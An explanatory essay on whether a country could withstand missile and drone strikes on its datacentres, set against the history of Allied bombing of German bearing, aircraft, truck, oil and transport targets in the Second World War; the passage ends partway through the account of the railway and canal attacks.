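# Whether a Nation Could Survive a Strike on Its Datacentres, and How Industrial Economies Have Withstood Attacks on Vital Targets

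## What a strike on datacentres is, and what survival would mean

A datacentre is a building or campus of computer servers, with its own power and cooling, that stores data and runs software for many users at once. Governments, banks, hospitals and armies now do much of their daily work on these servers, and a small number of large companies own many of the datacentres. An enemy can disable them with missiles or drones. A country would survive such a strike if, after losing most of its datacentres, it could still govern itself, produce what it needs and fight. Since the 1920s, air strategists have asked whether countries could survive attacks on other targets. Some began to argue then that a modern economy depends on a few vital sites and will stop if bombers destroy them.

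Whether a nation could survive a strike on its datacentres was mostly a hypothetical question until 2026. Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government datacentres in 2022, according to Microsoft, but such attacks became common only four years later. The Conflict and Environment Observatory's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* covers strikes in Russia, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds Iran, where a strike in March hit a datacentre linked to a state bank. None of these countries came close to losing all its computing, so their experience only partly answers the question.

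### Inside a datacentre

Servers use about 60% of a datacentre's electricity on average, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage systems use around 5%, and switches and routers up to another 5%. Cooling uses about 7% in the most efficient large sites and over 30% in less efficient enterprise sites. Batteries and generators provide backup during power cuts. A site needs nearly all of this equipment to run, so it can stop working even when most of its servers are undamaged, and repairs may then depend more on electrical or cooling equipment than on computers.

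Datacentres do three kinds of work, and losing each would affect a country differently. Ordinary cloud services are computing and storage that customers rent from a provider, for uses such as a bank's payment system, a shop's stock list or a court's case files. If these services stop, customers notice within minutes. AI training is the long calculation that builds a model from data. If it stops, nobody's work changes that day, but the next model is delayed or never finished. AI inference is the running of a finished model, for instance to answer a question or sort a batch of images. If it stops, anyone who relies on the results is affected immediately. A finished model is a set of files, so an owner who keeps a copy elsewhere can run it again on any suitable machines that remain.

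AI datacentres also use different hardware from ordinary ones. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars explain that ordinary datacentres run mainly on general-purpose processors and use five to fifteen kilowatts per rack of equipment. AI datacentres use densely packed graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, and a rack can need over a hundred kilowatts. A training run can occupy more than 100,000 of these chips. Vogt and Kollars estimate that inference needs about half the power of a training facility.

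One building often does several of these jobs. Two of the sites that Ukraine struck in October 2026, which belong to the Russian internet company Yandex, host both everyday cloud services and AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The mix is also shifting towards AI. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use rose 17% in datacentres worldwide in 2025, and 50% in AI-focused ones.

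### How providers plan for losing a site

Cloud companies expect buildings to fail and design for it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, groups its datacentres into regions, each a separate geographic area, and divides each region into several availability zones. A zone is one or more datacentres with their own power and network connections. Failover means moving work from a failed site to a working one, by hand or automatically.

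Suppose a pensions office needs six servers to handle its daily traffic and runs two in each of three zones. If one zone fails, the remaining four servers must do the work of six until the office starts two more elsewhere. That takes time and relies on the provider's control software, which may also be impaired. For customers who cannot accept the delay, AWS's *Zonal services* recommends running three servers in each zone, nine in all. If one zone then fails, six servers are still running and nobody has to intervene, but the office pays for 50% more servers than it needs on a normal day.

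If two zones are lost, three servers remain, half of what the office needs, and the arrangement was never meant to make up that shortfall. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones of a region are up to 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) apart, close enough to keep identical copies of data with a delay of a few thousandths of a second. The design allows for failures of power, water and fibre, and for earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not for armed attack. A separation of 60 miles is little protection against an enemy who means to hit more than one zone.

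*Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) reports that Iran's strikes in the Gulf took several zones offline at once, when the backup plan allowed for the loss of only one. The providers responded by moving work out of the region. Herzinger sees this as a point in favour of spreading computing across borders, though he leads defence policy for Asia at Microsoft and acknowledges that his employer gains if governments buy more cloud services. He is probably right about customers who had prepared. But AWS does not copy data from one region to another unless the customer arranges it, so a pensions office whose only records were in the lost zones would have nothing to move.

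### Three tests of survival

Whether a country "survives" depends on how survival is defined. NATO has to judge its members' readiness, and its *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* lists three functions that must continue under the worst conditions: government, essential services to the population, and civil support to military operations. NATO (2026) used the same three in July, when it called for identifying the private companies each function depends on. With a small change, they can serve as three tests of survival.

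The state still governs if it can take decisions, tell people about them and have them carried out. The economy meets essential needs if people still get food, water, energy, medical care and transport. A country could lose a good part of its national income and still meet this condition. The armed forces still fight if they can move, communicate and replace what they use up. This last condition is broader than NATO's wording, which covers only civilian support for the military. By NATO's figures, civilian firms provide around 90% of the transport for large military operations and over 70% of the satellite communications used for defence, so an outage that affects only civilian computers, such as those of a haulage company, can still disrupt the armed forces.

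NATO stresses that the three functions are connected, so that trouble in one may spread to another. But one can also continue for years after another has failed. When Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940, the Danish army stopped fighting within hours, but the government stayed in office until August 1943 and the shops stayed open. Poland's government, by contrast, lost the whole country in 1939 and went into exile, but Polish pilots and soldiers kept fighting under it from abroad.

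Russia in October 2026 is a milder example that involves datacentres. After the Ukrainian strikes, the Associated Press's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reported lasting trouble in banking, online shopping and ride-hailing. Commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. Over the same period, Russia increased its missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Essential services and government both suffered some damage, but the war effort showed none that an outsider could see. Russia kept most of its other computing, so the example shows little more than that the tests need separate answers.

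Tests of survival also need to specify a length of time. Almost any state can get through a day without card payments, but a month without them, with wages unpaid and suppliers refusing credit, is much harder. An army with full depots may pass the test in the first month and fail it in the sixth.

Once the depots are empty, the outcome depends on the industrial base, meaning the factories, energy, transport, skills and suppliers a state uses to produce civilian and military goods. Much of the theory of strategic bombing concerns ways to disable this base with limited force. The term "decapitation attack" can mean either killing a country's leaders, as the United States and Israel attempted in Iran in February 2026, or destroying a few sites on which everything else is supposed to depend. A country may withstand the first because deputies take over and the second because it has goods in stock,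 so evidence about one kind of attack is a poor guide to the other. A strike on datacentres is mainly an attack on vital sites, although it might also cut off a government's leaders if registers and message systems were lost.

### From damage to lost output

Destroying half of something seldom costs an economy half of what it produces. Four things decide how much it does cost:

- Spare capacity is plant or computing power that stands unused, or does unimportant work, and can take over.
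- Substitution means getting the same result with a different input, design or method.
- Buffer stocks are goods already made or on their way, which delay the effect of lost production.
- Repair time runs from the damage to restored output, and includes the wait for replacement equipment.

An invented factory shows how they combine. It builds 1,000 water pumps a week, each of which needs one bearing, and two plants each supply 500 bearings a week. Bombs destroy one plant, and repairs will take twelve weeks. If the factory had nothing to fall back on, it would build only 500 pumps a week during the repairs, a total loss of 6,000 pumps.

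Suppose instead that the factory has 1,500 bearings in its warehouse and in trucks on the road. From week 3 the surviving plant adds a night shift and makes 200 more a week. From week 7 the factory's engineers have a version of the pump that takes a different bearing, and a third firm can supply 150 of those. The damaged plant reopens at half its old rate in week 9 and returns to its full rate after week 12.

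| Week | Surviving plant | Different bearing | Repaired plant | From stock | Pumps built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 900 |
| 5 and 6 (each) | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 7 and 8 (each) | 700 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| 9 to 12 (each) | 700 | 150 | 250 | 100 put back | 1,000 |

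Customers notice nothing for the first three weeks. The shortage is worst in weeks 5 and 6, after the stock has run out and before the new design is ready. Although the attack destroyed half the factory's supply of an essential part, the factory loses only about 8% of its output over the twelve weeks, or 1,000 pumps out of 12,000.

The arithmetic behind the total is short. Add up each week's missing bearings, after counting the extra shift, the different bearing and the repaired plant, and then subtract the stock:

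(2 × 500) + (4 × 300) + (2 × 150) − 1,500 = 1,000

Each bearing in the warehouse can save only one pump. Without that stock, the factory would lose 2,500 pumps. The night shift helps every week for as long as the gap lasts, and without it the loss would be 2,600, even with the warehouse full at the start. Without the new design, the loss would be 1,500. If the damaged plant stayed shut for all twelve weeks, the loss would be 1,600, and the factory would go on losing 150 pumps a week after that. Repair time matters so much in a long war because the factory keeps losing output after its stock runs out, until the gap is closed.

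Computing fits this scheme, except that server time can't be stored. Its buffer stocks have to be copies of data, printed lists, or goods already on a shop's shelves when the ordering system fails. Spare capacity exists wherever a provider has idle servers or can drop unimportant work. A clerk with paper forms is a slow substitute for some software. Repair is the main worry. The IEA says a datacentre can become operational in two to three years, and that is in peacetime. Most experts cited by the Associated Press expected repairs in Russia to take months, if not years. Rebuilding also can't recover data if the only copy is lost.

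All of this assumes that the enemy strikes once. Suppose the bombers return to the pump factory's suppliers at the start of week 9. They destroy the plant that was about to reopen and halve the output of the one that had been running a night shift. The factory now gets 350 bearings a week from that plant and 150 of the different kind, so it can build only 500 pumps a week, starting immediately. The first attack didn't reduce production for three weeks. This one loses the factory 2,000 pumps in four, because the warehouse is empty and the night shift had already used the spare capacity. A third raid could remove the substitute as well, and every raid on a repaired plant restarts the wait for repairs. Repeated attacks can therefore defeat all four defences, provided that the attacker can keep finding the right places and getting through to them faster than the defender recovers.

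After a drone strike shut one of its five datacentres, Yandex said on 8 October 2026 that it had moved the work to its other sites, although customers might have trouble starting anything new (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). By the next morning, a second strike had disabled several modules at another Yandex site. The company then said it was very hard to give a date for restoring the equipment (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026).

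## Attempts to cripple industry by bombing a few factories, 1926 to 1944

The United States Army trained its future air commanders at the Air Corps Tactical School, which took that name in 1926. By the mid-1930s its instructors taught that an industrial economy is a web, in which each factory relies on others for parts, power and transport. They reasoned that an attacker could bomb only the few factories that many others depended on, and the resulting shortages would spread without further bombing. Historians call this the industrial web theory.

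The instructors liked to illustrate the idea with a 1936 flood at Pittsburgh, which shut a plant that made a simple spring for variable-pitch propellers. The shortage of springs delayed deliveries of new American aircraft. They reasoned that bombers should be able to cause the same kind of disruption deliberately.

For bombing a few factories to cripple an enemy's industry, several things had to be true. Analysts had to identify the vital factories from abroad. Bombers had to reach them by day without fighter escorts and hit single buildings from several miles up. The shortage also had to spread faster than the enemy could work around it, and the instructors examined this premise least. A propeller maker in peacetime could wait for its spring supplier to reopen, but a government at war would start looking for another spring at once.

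There was very little evidence for the theory. No country had yet gone through a long bombing campaign, and the school's staff had little information about German or Japanese industry, so they studied the American economy and assumed that others worked the same way. The theory still shaped policy. In August 1941 several former instructors wrote an air plan for a war with Germany. It listed 154 targets and aimed mainly to break down electric power, transport and oil.

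### Early evidence from Britain and the Soviet Union

By then Britain had been through the Blitz, the German bombing of its ports and industrial towns in 1940 and 1941. *War of attrition*, by the economic historians Harrison and Voth (2025), reports 41,000 deaths in the year to July 1941, and a million people lost their homes. Production suffered much less. Electricity use in the bombed cities suggests that economic activity fell by 10 to 25% straight after a raid and returned to normal within ten days in nearly every city. If a drop of 25% faded steadily over those ten days, the city lost a little more than one day's output. Coventry was the exception, taking six weeks to recover from the raids of November 1940.

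British war production rose in both years. The bombing's more lasting effect was to tie up people and equipment. By 1941 civil defence and the emergency services occupied 700,000 full-time workers and 1.5 million part-time ones, and Britain had less to send to the Mediterranean and the Far East.

But the Blitz was a poor test of the web theory. The German air force spread its attacks over many towns, had no fleet of heavy four-engined bombers, and over the whole war dropped less than 4% of the tonnage the Allies dropped on Germany. According to Harrison and Voth, Hitler concluded that bombing British war industry was a waste of effort, while British leaders decided to bomb Germany much harder.

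The Soviet Union lost far more industry than Britain, and faster. As German armies advanced in the second half of 1941, Soviet officials moved whole factories by train to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. By the official count, they moved 1,523 enterprises between July and November. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Soviet economic planning, later wrote that industrial output fell by more than half between June and November. Aircraft production dropped from about 2,300 in September to about 600 in December. Some of this loss came from plants that the Germans captured, so the figures overstate the loss caused by the move alone.

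Voznesensky also reported that ball bearing output in December was one twenty-first of what it had been in June. American planners would soon try to cause a similar loss in Germany. The shortage did not keep Soviet production down for long, and the country built around 25,000 aircraft in 1942, compared with fewer than 16,000 in 1941. This shows that a state can lose nearly all its output of a vital component for a time and go on fighting. It doesn't prove that bearings were unimportant, because the recovery came with terrible suffering for Soviet civilians and allies sent supplies.

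### How economists ranked German industries

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, the commander of the US Army Air Forces, asked how quickly bombing would weaken Germany and when the Allies could invade. The new Committee of Operations Analysts began work on both questions. *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes the committee's members, who included a Morgan banker, a Princeton historian and several intelligence officers. None of them was an expert in industrial engineering or management.

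The committee never gave Arnold a date. It did work out a method for comparing industries, which came down to seven questions:

- How little of the product could the enemy manage with before its front-line forces suffered?
- How much could it produce if it used every plant in Europe?
- How far would stocks and substitutes cover a gap?
- Where are the plants, and what share of capacity does each one hold?
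- How well would the buildings and machines stand up to bombs, and how easily could the enemy replace them?
- How long would it take for the loss of a plant to weaken the front?
- How large a bomber force would the job need?

The first question was harder to answer than it seemed, because people in an industry tend to assume they need everything they use. American railway experts told the analysts that any cut in capacity would have serious effects. After further study, the analysts estimated that the United States could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harm to the war effort.

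A second group of Americans, the Enemy Objectives Unit, worked on the same problem in London. The economist W. W. Rostow, a former member, recalled in *Waging Economic Warfare From London* that the unit formally belonged to the US embassy. *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes its staff analysing targets building by building and copying the markings from a pile of German ball bearings. The unit called an enemy's spare capacity its "cushion", and goods still on their way to the user, like the pump factory's bearings on trucks, its "pipeline". "Depth" meant how many stages of production, and therefore how much time, separated a factory from the front.

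On 8 March 1943 the Committee of Operations Analysts told Arnold that it was better to destroy a great deal of a few essential industries than a little of many. It said the loss of some sixty targets would gravely impair, and might paralyse, the war effort of Germany and its European allies. Fighter aircraft came first on its list, ball bearings second and oil third. Transport, a main target in the 1941 plan, had dropped to ninth on the list, and electric power was not on it.

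Bearings let shafts and wheels turn with little friction, and almost every engine and vehicle needs them. A typical aircraft engine used more than 1,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt*, and an 88 mm anti-aircraft gun used 47. The committee argued that about half of the supply came from the small Bavarian town of Schweinfurt, that only large plants could make the full range, and that nobody could keep useful stocks. It expected the first effects within about a month.

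The figure for Schweinfurt was about right, but the assumption about stocks was badly wrong. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* adds that the committee overestimated how vulnerable the plants were and underestimated how far Germany could economise on bearings. Some of the committee's other errors came from treating German industry as a copy of American industry, a habit the Tactical School had started. For example, the committee thought machine tools might run short, but German firms kept them for decades and had a comfortable reserve.

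### The raids on Schweinfurt

The final plan for the combined British and American bomber offensive listed 76 targets in six industries, and its planners expected to eliminate 76% of German bearing production. Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, did not want to take part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* reports that he dismissed bearings and other bottlenecks as "panacea targets" and claimed that his crews could not find a town the size of Schweinfurt at night. The US Eighth Air Force therefore attacked alone, by day and beyond the range of its escort fighters.

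On 17 August 1943 about 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and the defenders shot down 36. A second force bombed an aircraft factory at Regensburg the same day, and the Americans lost 60 bombers in all. The fullest account of the results is the *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff of over a thousand soldiers and civilians examined German factories and records around the end of the war. It puts Schweinfurt's September output at 35% of the level before the raid. Maxwell Air Force Base's *‘Black Thursday’* says only that the raid cut production by 34%. The two figures are consistent if the second covers the whole of Germany, because Schweinfurt made half of the country's output and a 65% loss there would reduce the total by about a third.

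The Eighth Air Force returned eight weeks later, on 14 October. German fighters and guns shot down 62 of the 228 bombers that reached the town, more than a quarter, and another 138 came home damaged. According to the National WWII Museum's *“Black Thursday” October 14, 1943*, the bombers dropped 1,122 high-explosive bombs, of which 143 landed in the factory area and 88 were direct hits.

*Mission 8*, a press report from that week, says air force officers told the crews before take-off that success might shorten the war by six months. The air force afterwards told reporters that it had knocked out at least a quarter of German bearing production, but the museum puts the actual fall at 10%. Harrison and Voth say the 1943 raids destroyed up to half of Germany's existing bearing capacity, which is a different measure from output.

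After October the Americans stopped sending bombers so far without escorts, and nobody attacked Schweinfurt again for four months. German weapons production kept growing. The air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, and monthly output of tanks and other armoured vehicles peaked at 1,854 in December 1944. Harrison and Voth warn that part of this "production miracle" was illusory, because the official index made the armaments minister, Albert Speer, look more successful than he was and did not reflect a decline in quality. They still regard most of the growth as real.

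According to the Survey, bearing output was back at its old level by the autumn of 1944, and its investigators found no evidence that the campaign had measurably affected essential war production. Decades later, in an article for Outlook India, John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, called attacks of this kind "sadly useless". But one German witness, whose interrogation appears on the military history website EUCMH (2022), said that the bearing industry never quite regained its original position and that shortages of bearings and fuel had held up the new jet aircraft, though a shortage in one programme could easily be hidden in totals for a whole economy.

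### Why the shortage never reached the front

Speer explained the recovery in a signed statement of 11 July 1945, which EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces. He said, among other things, that bearings had been taking six to eight months to get from the maker to the user, and that his ministry cut this to 14 days.

If bearings spend six months on the way, the pipeline holds six months' output. Cutting the delay to two weeks releases about five and a half months' supply, once. How long that lasts depends on the gap it has to fill:

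months covered = stock released ÷ (monthly need − monthly output)

If industry needs a normal month's output of bearings each month and raids remove a third of production, the released bearings cover the gap for about sixteen months. In some cases the delay had originally been only three months, and the released bearings would then last eight or nine. These estimates assume that the right types were in the pipeline, which can't have been true everywhere. Individual firms also had reserves. According to another interrogation published by EUCMH (2022), a single store near Magdeburg held several months' supply of every type that aircraft-engine makers used.

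Imports helped less. Sweden supplied roughly a tenth of the bearings Germany needed until the end of 1943, and the Allies were pressing it to sell less. Swedish bearings could fill shortages of particular sizes, but there were too few to replace Schweinfurt's output.

Redesign reduced the demand for bearings. Speer claimed savings of 50 to 60% in various kinds of equipment, where engineers either left bearings out or fitted simpler ones. Most of these bearings had evidently been useful but not essential. Large-scale substitution was impossible in aircraft engines, however, so the savings elsewhere mattered mainly because they left more bearings for the engines.

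The physical damage was less severe than it looked from the air. Survey investigators found that at Schweinfurt, and at most of the other bombed plants they examined, heavy steel machines still worked after the roofs above them had collapsed. Germany also had machine tools on order for new bearing factories, and Speer's officials used them to replace what the raids had destroyed.

The government put one man, Philipp Kessler, in charge of the industry and gave him priority for labour and materials. He moved much of the production out of Schweinfurt to sites elsewhere in Franconia and in Lower Silesia. Harrison and Voth report that Germany relocated 4,100 factories across all industries in the year to November 1944, which took more than 70% of its available building materials. The new plants were less efficient and depended more on the railways.

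All of these measures took time, and the Americans did not return for eight weeks after the first raid and four months after the second. The pipeline gave the quickest relief and probably helped most in the first weeks, while dispersal and new machines mattered more later. Germany was also unusually well placed to adapt in 1943. Much of its industry worked a single shift, civilians still consumed a good deal, and the supply of bearings had been more than adequate before the raids, a point that Harrison and Voth take from the economist Mancur Olson.

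### Whether faster raids would have worked

Speer believed that the Allies had chosen the right target and then given up too soon. He told his interrogators that the raid on Schweinfurt caused a crisis, and that the delay before the next one gave Germany time to recover. He thought a sustained campaign would have seriously weakened arms production over two months and stopped it after about four. Many air force writers have quoted him, because his view suggests that the theory was sound and only the execution failed.

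He said a proper campaign would have required the Allies to hit every bearing plant at the same time, then repeat the attack three or four times at two-week intervals without waiting for photographs of the damage. They would then have had to wreck each attempt at rebuilding with two heavy raids in a row every eight weeks, and keep up the whole campaign for six months.

That schedule comes to about eight raids on each plant, and Speer elsewhere counted five or six plants that mattered. The Allies would have needed about forty successful raids in half a year. In the half-year that began in August 1943 they managed two, both on the same town. At October's rate of loss, a force of 228 bombers without replacements would have been down to about 64 after four raids.

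The RAF could have added night raids on Schweinfurt, as the British Air Ministry wanted, but Harris refused. When he did send more than 700 bombers there in February 1944, many crews dropped their bombs short of the town. Long-range escort fighters made regular daylight raids possible at about the same time, but by then Kessler had had four months to spread the industry out.

Speer's forecast is also open to doubt. He was a prisoner answering a hypothetical question about an industry he was credited with rescuing, and he put the first raid in the wrong month. Harrison and Voth note that it is hard to find any German source with a clear reason to tell the truth. Speer's figures fit together poorly, too. If cutting transit times had released five months' supply, arms production should have lasted longer than four months even with no new bearings. Shortages of particular types could explain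 the difference, since a single missing size can hold up an engine, but Speer did not mention them.

The Survey's conclusions are closer to Speer's than people often suppose. The Survey found that no single attack put an indispensable industry permanently out of action, and that targets had to be attacked repeatedly. Unlike Speer, it considered this a formidable job for the bombers of 1943 and early 1944. Speer was probably right that forty raids would have hurt Germany badly, but that does little to support the industrial web theory, whose appeal had been that a few strikes would be enough. Harrison and Voth call it a wish dream to hope that attacks on a few critical industries could halt war production.

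### Aircraft and truck factories

Attacks on the aircraft industry, the committee's first choice, had much the same result. In the last week of February 1944 American bombers, this time with fighter escorts, dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants, and over the following weeks they hit every plant the Allies knew of. Yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than it had in January. Airframe makers had a lot of idle capacity, their machine tools survived, and Speer's ministry took over production and split it among small sites. The escorts did more harm than the bombs, shooting down so many German fighters and killing so many experienced pilots that by spring the German air force could no longer put up effective resistance.

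Truck production is the strongest evidence that bombing a few factories could cripple an industry. Three plants built most of Germany's trucks. A single raid on 6 August 1944 knocked out the Opel works at Brandenburg, which never recovered, and attacks in September and October did the same to Daimler-Benz. Nobody bombed the third plant, Ford at Cologne, but its output fell sharply because bombs had destroyed some of its suppliers and cut its power. This was very nearly what the instructors had predicted in the 1930s. By December Germany was making trucks at only about 35% of the rate it had managed in the first half of the year.

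Speer explained that vehicle makers used conveyor lines in multi-storey buildings, so the collapse of one building stopped whole sections of the line, and no improvisation could make up for it. A machine shop could restart with whatever tools still worked. He thought chemical works were the hardest to restore, because they produce nothing until every stage is running again. Timing probably mattered too, since by late 1944 the raids were far heavier than in 1943 and Germany had much less slack.

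## How attacks on oil and transport brought down war production, 1944 to 1945

Truck production collapsed in the same months that overall German arms production passed its peak. *Anhang*, an appendix of wartime statistics, reprints the German statistician Rolf Wagenführ's monthly index of arms production, in which 100 is the average output for January and February 1942.

| Month | Armaments index |
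|---|---|
| January–February 1942 | 100 |
| December 1942 | 181 |
| May 1943 | 232 |
| February 1944 | 231 |
| July 1944 | 322 |
| December 1944 | 263 |
| January 1945 | 227 |

German war production more than tripled in two and a half years while Allied bombing intensified. It stayed flat for nine months from May 1943, then rose by almost 40% over the next five. Even in January 1945, after eight months of raids on oil plants and four months of heavy raids on railways, it was about as high as in the summer of 1943.

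### Why output rose under bombing

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributed the growth mainly to slack in the German economy. Hitler had planned for short wars, and in September 1941 he was so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production. Fewer German women worked in industry than in the First World War, and the working week was shorter than in Britain. After the defeat outside Moscow that winter, the government could therefore draw on a great deal of unused capacity, as well as the factories and workers of occupied countries.

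In *Disintegration*, a chapter of *The Wages of Destruction*, the economic historian Adam Tooze describes an economy with less slack. He reports that war spending took 60% of Germany's net national product in 1943, a higher share than in any other country at war. The two accounts are compatible if Germany had slack in 1941 but had used most of it by 1943, which would also help to explain why production stopped growing.

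Speer preferred to credit his own reforms. His ministry cut the number of weapon types, discouraged small design changes and told firms to stop polishing parts that didn't need it. It also changed how the state paid firms. Older contracts paid a firm its costs plus a percentage, so it earned more by spending more. From May 1942 the government generally fixed a price in advance, and the firm kept at least part of any savings.

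Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, tested this story against the yearly audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. These firms had worked under fixed prices since 1937, and in 1938 the government had told them to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. Most of the gains in output per worker came before Speer took office, as workforces learned the job. After that, output grew because the firms had more machines and more people. Budraß, Scherner and Streb warn that other arms industries may have been different.

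They also find several faults in the index. Speer's officials chose two weak months as the starting point, which made later growth look better. The officials also counted weapons made in occupied countries, and old aircraft that workshops had only repaired. The peak is suspect too, because according to Tooze, the record figures for July 1944 that Speer announced to Nazi party leaders included the output he expected in the first week of August.

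The last surge came mostly from giving the aircraft industry priority over others. After the raids on aircraft plants in February 1944, a new Fighter Staff took charge of aircraft production, and Tooze attributes two-thirds of the rise in the index between February and July to the Fighter Staff. Some of that rise was due to earlier work, since even a simple fighter took six months to build and the Air Ministry had recruited more than half a million extra workers in 1943. Speer admitted to journalists in June that he had also moved capacity from tank makers to aircraft production.

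Fighter production also depended heavily on coercion. The Fighter Staff imposed a 72-hour week and used many concentration camp prisoners. By one estimate, prisoners working for SS subcontractors produced 35% of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory in the summer of 1944. Flossenbürg was one of the camps that supplied the factory, and at least 20,000 people died there and in its subcamps. By then, foreigners made up a third of all workers in German arms production. A government able to force fewer people to work could not have drawn on this much extra labour.

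### The oil campaign

Oil was third on the American analysts' list of March 1943, but the Allies did little about it for another year. Germany had hardly any crude oil of its own. Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, but its main source was thirteen plants that made synthetic fuel from coal. Three smaller plants joined them in 1944. The Survey describes these synthetic fuel plants as Germany's only source of aviation fuel.

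American bombers attacked Germany's synthetic oil plants on 12 May 1944 and again on 28 May. The main effort had to wait until after the Normandy landings in June, but by July the Allies had hit every major plant. According to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*, synthetic output fell from 316,000 tons in April to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel from the same plants fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, a loss of 97% in five months. Output recovered a little in November and December but never came near its old level.

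German officials responded much as they had at Schweinfurt. They put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairs and gave him priority for labour and materials, and he used up to 350,000 workers. But a synthetic fuel plant was a huge, interconnected chemical works, so they could not split it among sheds in the countryside as Philipp Kessler had done with bearing production. They were still working on dispersed and underground plants when the war ended.

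The repair crews were fast, and for a time they nearly kept up. Leuna, the largest plant, had the thickest anti-aircraft defences in Europe and an effective smoke screen. The Survey used the plant's own records to reconstruct what happened there:

| Attacks in 1944 | Time until production restarted | Highest output the Survey records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | about 10 days | partial |
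| 28 May | 6 days | 75% of capacity, early July |
| 7 July | 2 days | 53%, 19 July |
| 20 July | 3 days | 35%, 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more by 7 October | 11 weeks | 28%, 20 November |
| Six heavy raids in November and December | not given | 15%, January 1945 |

Each time the Leuna plant recovered from a raid, it reached a lower level of production than the time before. After the raid of 7 July, workers restarted the plant in two days and brought it back to more than half its capacity in twelve, but the bombers returned the day after it reached that level. From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna's production averaged 9% of capacity.

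This took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs on a single plant, about 50% more than the Allies dropped in the entire campaign against Schweinfurt's bearing factories. Only about 15% of the bombs dropped in 651 attacks on oil hit their specific targets, according to Maxwell Air Force Base. The Allies could keep up such inaccurate bombing because their bomber fleet had grown so much. According to Tooze, it could carry 4,000 tons at once in March 1943 and 20,000 tons by July 1944.

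The raids also cut the supply of nitrogen, which the planners had not been aiming at. Two of the synthetic fuel plants made 60% of Germany's nitrogen, which goes into explosives and fertiliser. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. The government first protected ammunition by taking nitrogen from farmers, who had received 54% of the supply in the previous crop year and were now to get none. When that reserve ran out, factories began to pack shells partly with rock salt. Wagenführ's index for explosives alone dropped from 267 in July to 182 in August.

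Rubber output also fell, to about a sixth of its wartime peak by the end of 1944. The largest synthetic rubber plant relied on hydrogen from Leuna and stopped when Leuna did. The Air Corps Tactical School had predicted that shortages would spread in this way, but the Survey found no sign that lack of rubber had held up the army or the factories before the war ended.

### From fuel plants to the front

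Fuel stocks covered Germany's shortfall for about half a year. According to 429 Squadron's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*, reserves of aviation fuel were at their highest level of the war when the attacks began in May 1944. From that month the armed forces and industry used more oil than Germany produced, and in six months they had almost used up their stocks.

The air force ran short of fuel first. It had already reduced pilot training and now cut it again, just when American escort fighters were killing its experienced pilots faster than it could replace them. In August engine makers also shortened the final test run of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour.

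Meanwhile aircraft production kept rising. The air force accepted a record 3,375 fighters in September 1944, but only a minority of the new aircraft appeared in combat. The Survey interviewed German generals and officials but couldn't establish what had happened to the rest. Some may have crashed on delivery flights or stood on airfields without fuel or a pilot, and others may have been counted in the statistics but never built.

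The fuel shortage reached the army in the winter. Tooze reports that 1,800 tanks set out with one load of petrol each for the Ardennes offensive, which began on 16 December, and that the plan depended on capturing Allied fuel. The army didn't capture enough, and many armoured units were lost when their tanks ran out. In February and March 1945 the Germans assembled 1,200 tanks on the Vistula against the Red Army, but the tanks could not move for lack of petrol, and Soviet troops overran them. Tank production had reached its wartime peak in December, so the German tank programme was doing very well by the armaments index even though the army lacked the fuel to use many of its tanks.

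### Coal, railways and canals

German industry ran on coal, much of it from the Ruhr, and coal made up about 40% of what the railways carried. Canals and rivers carried a fifth or more of all freight, and commercial road haulage under 3%. The railways had spare lines and yards at the start of the war and were well maintained throughout, and the scattered raids before September 1944 did them no serious harm.

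That month the Allies began to attack marshalling yards, bridges, tracks and moving trains much more heavily. A marshalling yard is where railway workers sort wagons from many places into trains. A full trainload of coal can often go straight through, but a few wagons of gearboxes need sorting, so manufactured parts were the first goods to go astray. Railway workers loaded about 900,000 wagons in the week ending 19 August, 700,000 in the last week of October, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March.

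The waterways failed faster. On 23 September bombers cut the two canals that linked the Ruhr with the north coast and central Germany. Three weeks later a bomb set off a demolition charge that German engineers had placed on a bridge at Cologne, and the wreckage blocked the Rhine. Coal barges stopped reaching southern Germany. According to Tooze, only one ore train in fifty was reaching the Ruhr in early October, and no coal left the Ruhr by rail between 14 and 18 October.

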